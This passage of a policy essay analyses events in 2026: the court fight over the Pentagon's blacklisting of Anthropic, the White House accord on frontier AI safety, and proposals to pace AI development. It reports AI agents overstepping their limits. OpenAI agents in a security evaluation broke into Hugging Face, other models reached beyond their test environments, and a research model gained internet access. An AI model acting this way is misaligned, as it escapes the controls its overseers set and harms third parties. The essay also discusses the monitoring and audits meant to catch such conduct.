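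The government's best argument is that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk for the army that relies on it, even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials accountable to the public must decide how to conduct a war. The worry about dependence is reasonable and would justify buying from another supplier, but it is a weaker justification for telling contractors to cut all ties with the company.

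### What the courts decided

The government had used two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Law used against Anthropic | An older military procurement law with a narrower definition of risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
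| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's actions for the time being | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim". The appeals judges in Washington gave more weight to the fact that the country was at war. When they declined to suspend the exclusion in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

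The September majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. This reasoning could affect other safety pledges, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and on the majority's reading the ability to build in such safeguards is part of the risk.

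Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the exclusion still applies to the Pentagon's own use of Claude and contractors'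 use of it on Pentagon work, a much narrower scope than the government first announced.

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system the military depends on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A developer may still refuse to sell to the military, but after a sale it will find it harder to add a safeguard the military does not want.

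### Why Anthropic's limits held and Google's did not

Google gave up a similar pledge a year earlier. In 2018 thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google responded by promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed both promises from its published principles. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, wrote on Google's blog that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. No official had given Google a deadline or threatened to blacklist it.

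The pledge that faced the greater threat was thus the one that survived. Two cases cannot establish why, but there are several plausible reasons.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. By September, Basu reported, a leaked prospectus for its planned share offering described how the company could reach a valuation above $2 trillion, about ten thousand times the contract's value. The ban on dealing with contractors might have been far more expensive than losing the contract, and when Anthropic refused, it could not know that a judge would block the government within a month. Still, it had other customers and access to the courts, which gave it an acceptable alternative to giving in, unlike Soviet Russia, which had 48 hours to answer Germany's ultimatum.

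Keeping its military limits also did not slow Anthropic's research. A pause in training lets rivals catch up, whereas refusing to sell a model for one use costs money without making the model any worse. This may help explain how the company could drop its promise to pause and defend its military limits in the same week.

The form of the demand probably mattered too. Anthropic could satisfy Hegseth only by signing a new term, and everyone would have known it had backed down. It had already relaxed its vaguer restrictions on national security work without an ultimatum. Google edited a web page when it chose to, and by then the employees who had won the promise in 2018 were protesting in smaller numbers. A public threat may therefore be a poor way to make a company abandon a pledge, because it makes giving in more embarrassing.

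Anthropic kept its pledge but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and its refusal does not prevent the Pentagon from using another developer's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government had rejected any restrictions. If a rival agrees to unrestricted use, Anthropic's pledge will have protected the company's reputation more than the public.

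### From the summer's incidents to the call for a slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By mid-September, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of their models reaching beyond their test environments.

Employees of AI companies were among the first to call for a change. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed the government as well as their employers' rivals abroad, presumably because they did not expect one company to slow down alone.

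On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful results. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These decisions show that a leading developer will stop briefly when something has visibly gone wrong, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop for months over a danger that its tests only suggest.

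After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity, chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and others said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He wrote that Anthropic was committing to this on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

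Amodei also ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself would be the hardest. He argued that slowing such AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety.

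OpenAI already backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to admit outside evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also begun discussing an industry body to test models before release, even before the alarm of September. The main opposition to binding rules came from the White House. In mid-September Trump was still calling the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

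### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's second pause had two days left when they signed. Trump had ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

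The signatories agreed on "four layers of controls and audits". The table's wording follows the extracts in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*.

| Layer | What a company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | Which results should stop training or release |
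| Internal checks | Give a team the power to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | How the team could overrule managers |
| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | How quickly, and whether the public learns of them |

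The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, as Mascellino noted. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball pointed out that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rules on deceptive statements.

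Supporters disagreed about how much the companies had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the commitment a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, with questions still to answer.

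The board committee may be the accord's most useful idea. If such a committee had heard directly from OpenAI's safety staff before the Hugging Face break-in, the staff's warnings would at least have been harder to ignore. The committee would also leave a record of what the directors knew, which they might not want to explain in court.

Most of the criticism concerned the outside assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different quality, since a developer could hire the firm that designed its controls or exclude the worst risks from the review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may do them, but the promise does allow both practices. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and other specialists had proposed remedies in the AI Evaluator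 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depended on their findings. The four layers include none of these conditions.

Even a good audit may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this point about outside testing two weeks before the accord, telling Rubio-Licht that evaluators would also need a way to report failures to outsiders and that companies would have to be required to correct them. The accord asks companies to fix problems, but nobody outside the company can require them to do so.

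### What had changed by December

In October, METR published a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, tested the system for three weeks and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. In November, OpenAI announced that its frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

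This is close to what the accord calls for, but the accord did little to bring it about. METR's review concerned the system as it stood in July, and OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. The work gave evaluators more bargaining power by showing that they could find serious faults. But they still need a company's permission for access, and in October Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's version of such access would produce meaningful oversight.

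California's lawsuit strengthened the state's bargaining position against OpenAI. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. OpenAI already faced a class action over the same attack, in which the plaintiffs argued that its agents' autonomy did not excuse the company. The accord carries no penalty, but these cases could result in one. A judge could also treat the accord's four layers as evidence of what a careful developer should do, which would make the accord matter more than its signatories intended.

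The midterm elections in November gave Democrats more power in Congress. The News International had linked the accord to voters' concern about AI before the elections, so this pressure on the White House may have eased afterward. But the result also made federal legislation somewhat more likely than in September, when Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new rules. He can still veto a bill, so the change is modest until the two parties agree on one.

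**The fall in AI shares** gave investors more power over the developers. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 per cent, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. If money is scarce for everyone, the whole industry may slow down, and each developer would lose less ground by keeping its safety pledges. But a developer that needs to raise funds has a stronger reason to release its next model on time. At the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, even as Altman delayed its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

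### Proposals to slow everyone down

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

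Sacks's complaint has some merit, because a leading developer can afford assessments more easily than a newcomer can, but a compulsory wait would also hold back the leader. If Congress passed such a law, the government would gain a great deal of bargaining power over every frontier developer. Each developer would also lose less by being careful, because its rivals would have to wait too. The proposal alone has neither effect. It mainly shows that at least one company subject to the September accord thought the accord insufficient.

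On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. They suggested *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as a measure. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

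Anthropic answered within a week. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and was easy to game. He also thought using it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The naval powers made a similar shift after 1922, when they capped their battleships and began competing in cruisers.

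The exchange of November and December did not yet limit anyone. If it led to a limit that companies could check, any developer willing to race would be in a weaker position, because the others could see the breach and respond. Kaplan's publication of figures was a small step toward such a limit, and it gave rivals information they could use, which a signature would not.

### Staff as a source of pressure

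By late November, the strongest objections seemed to come from inside the companies. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two developers no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

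Employees can put a kind of pressure on a developer that the federal government so far has not. They often learn of test results before the board does, and a company cannot quickly replace people who can train frontier models. One resignation helped to set off the September calls for a slowdown. But warnings from OpenAI's staff had little effect before the summer's break-in, so employees may lose bargaining power if the autumn's alarm fades.

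The outcome also depends on what employees ask for. Keeping a strong model for internal use would satisfy those who object to its release, and the company could still use it to build the next one. Employees who want training to stop are asking for a much larger sacrifice, like the one in the pause promises that four leading developers had weakened or dropped by July.

### How closely the accord resembles a promise made under duress

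The accord only slightly resembles a promise made under pressure. Nobody is known to have threatened a company that declined to sign. A new federal law was unlikely because Trump opposed one, and it would hardly have punished the signatories who wanted one.

The strongest argument on the other side is that the signing came four days after the appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Any chief executive invited to the White House that week had a recent example of what this administration might do to a company that refused. Refusing would have been particularly awkward for Amodei, whose case was still open. The ruling quite possibly helped persuade executives to attend, though the public record does not show it.

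But the terms were milder than one would expect from coercion. Germany demanded more from Russia than Russia would ever have offered, whereas Trump asked Anthropic and OpenAI for less than the employee-like access they had promised evaluators two weeks earlier. For these two developers, the accord was closer to the government publicly lowering its expectations. xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had given an F in July, probably had more to change, so it may have faced more pressure.

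The terms are mild, so a company would gain little by breaking them, but the six signatures are weak evidence of who would accept a real sacrifice. The text is so general that a company could do very little and still claim to have complied.

Two months is too short to show whether the accord lasts. In December, the government that obtained it was still in office, the public was still alarmed, and investors and courts were still asking about safety. By early May 1918, two months after Brest-Litovsk, Russia had ratified the treaty and given up the territory, but Germany had not yet demanded the gold.
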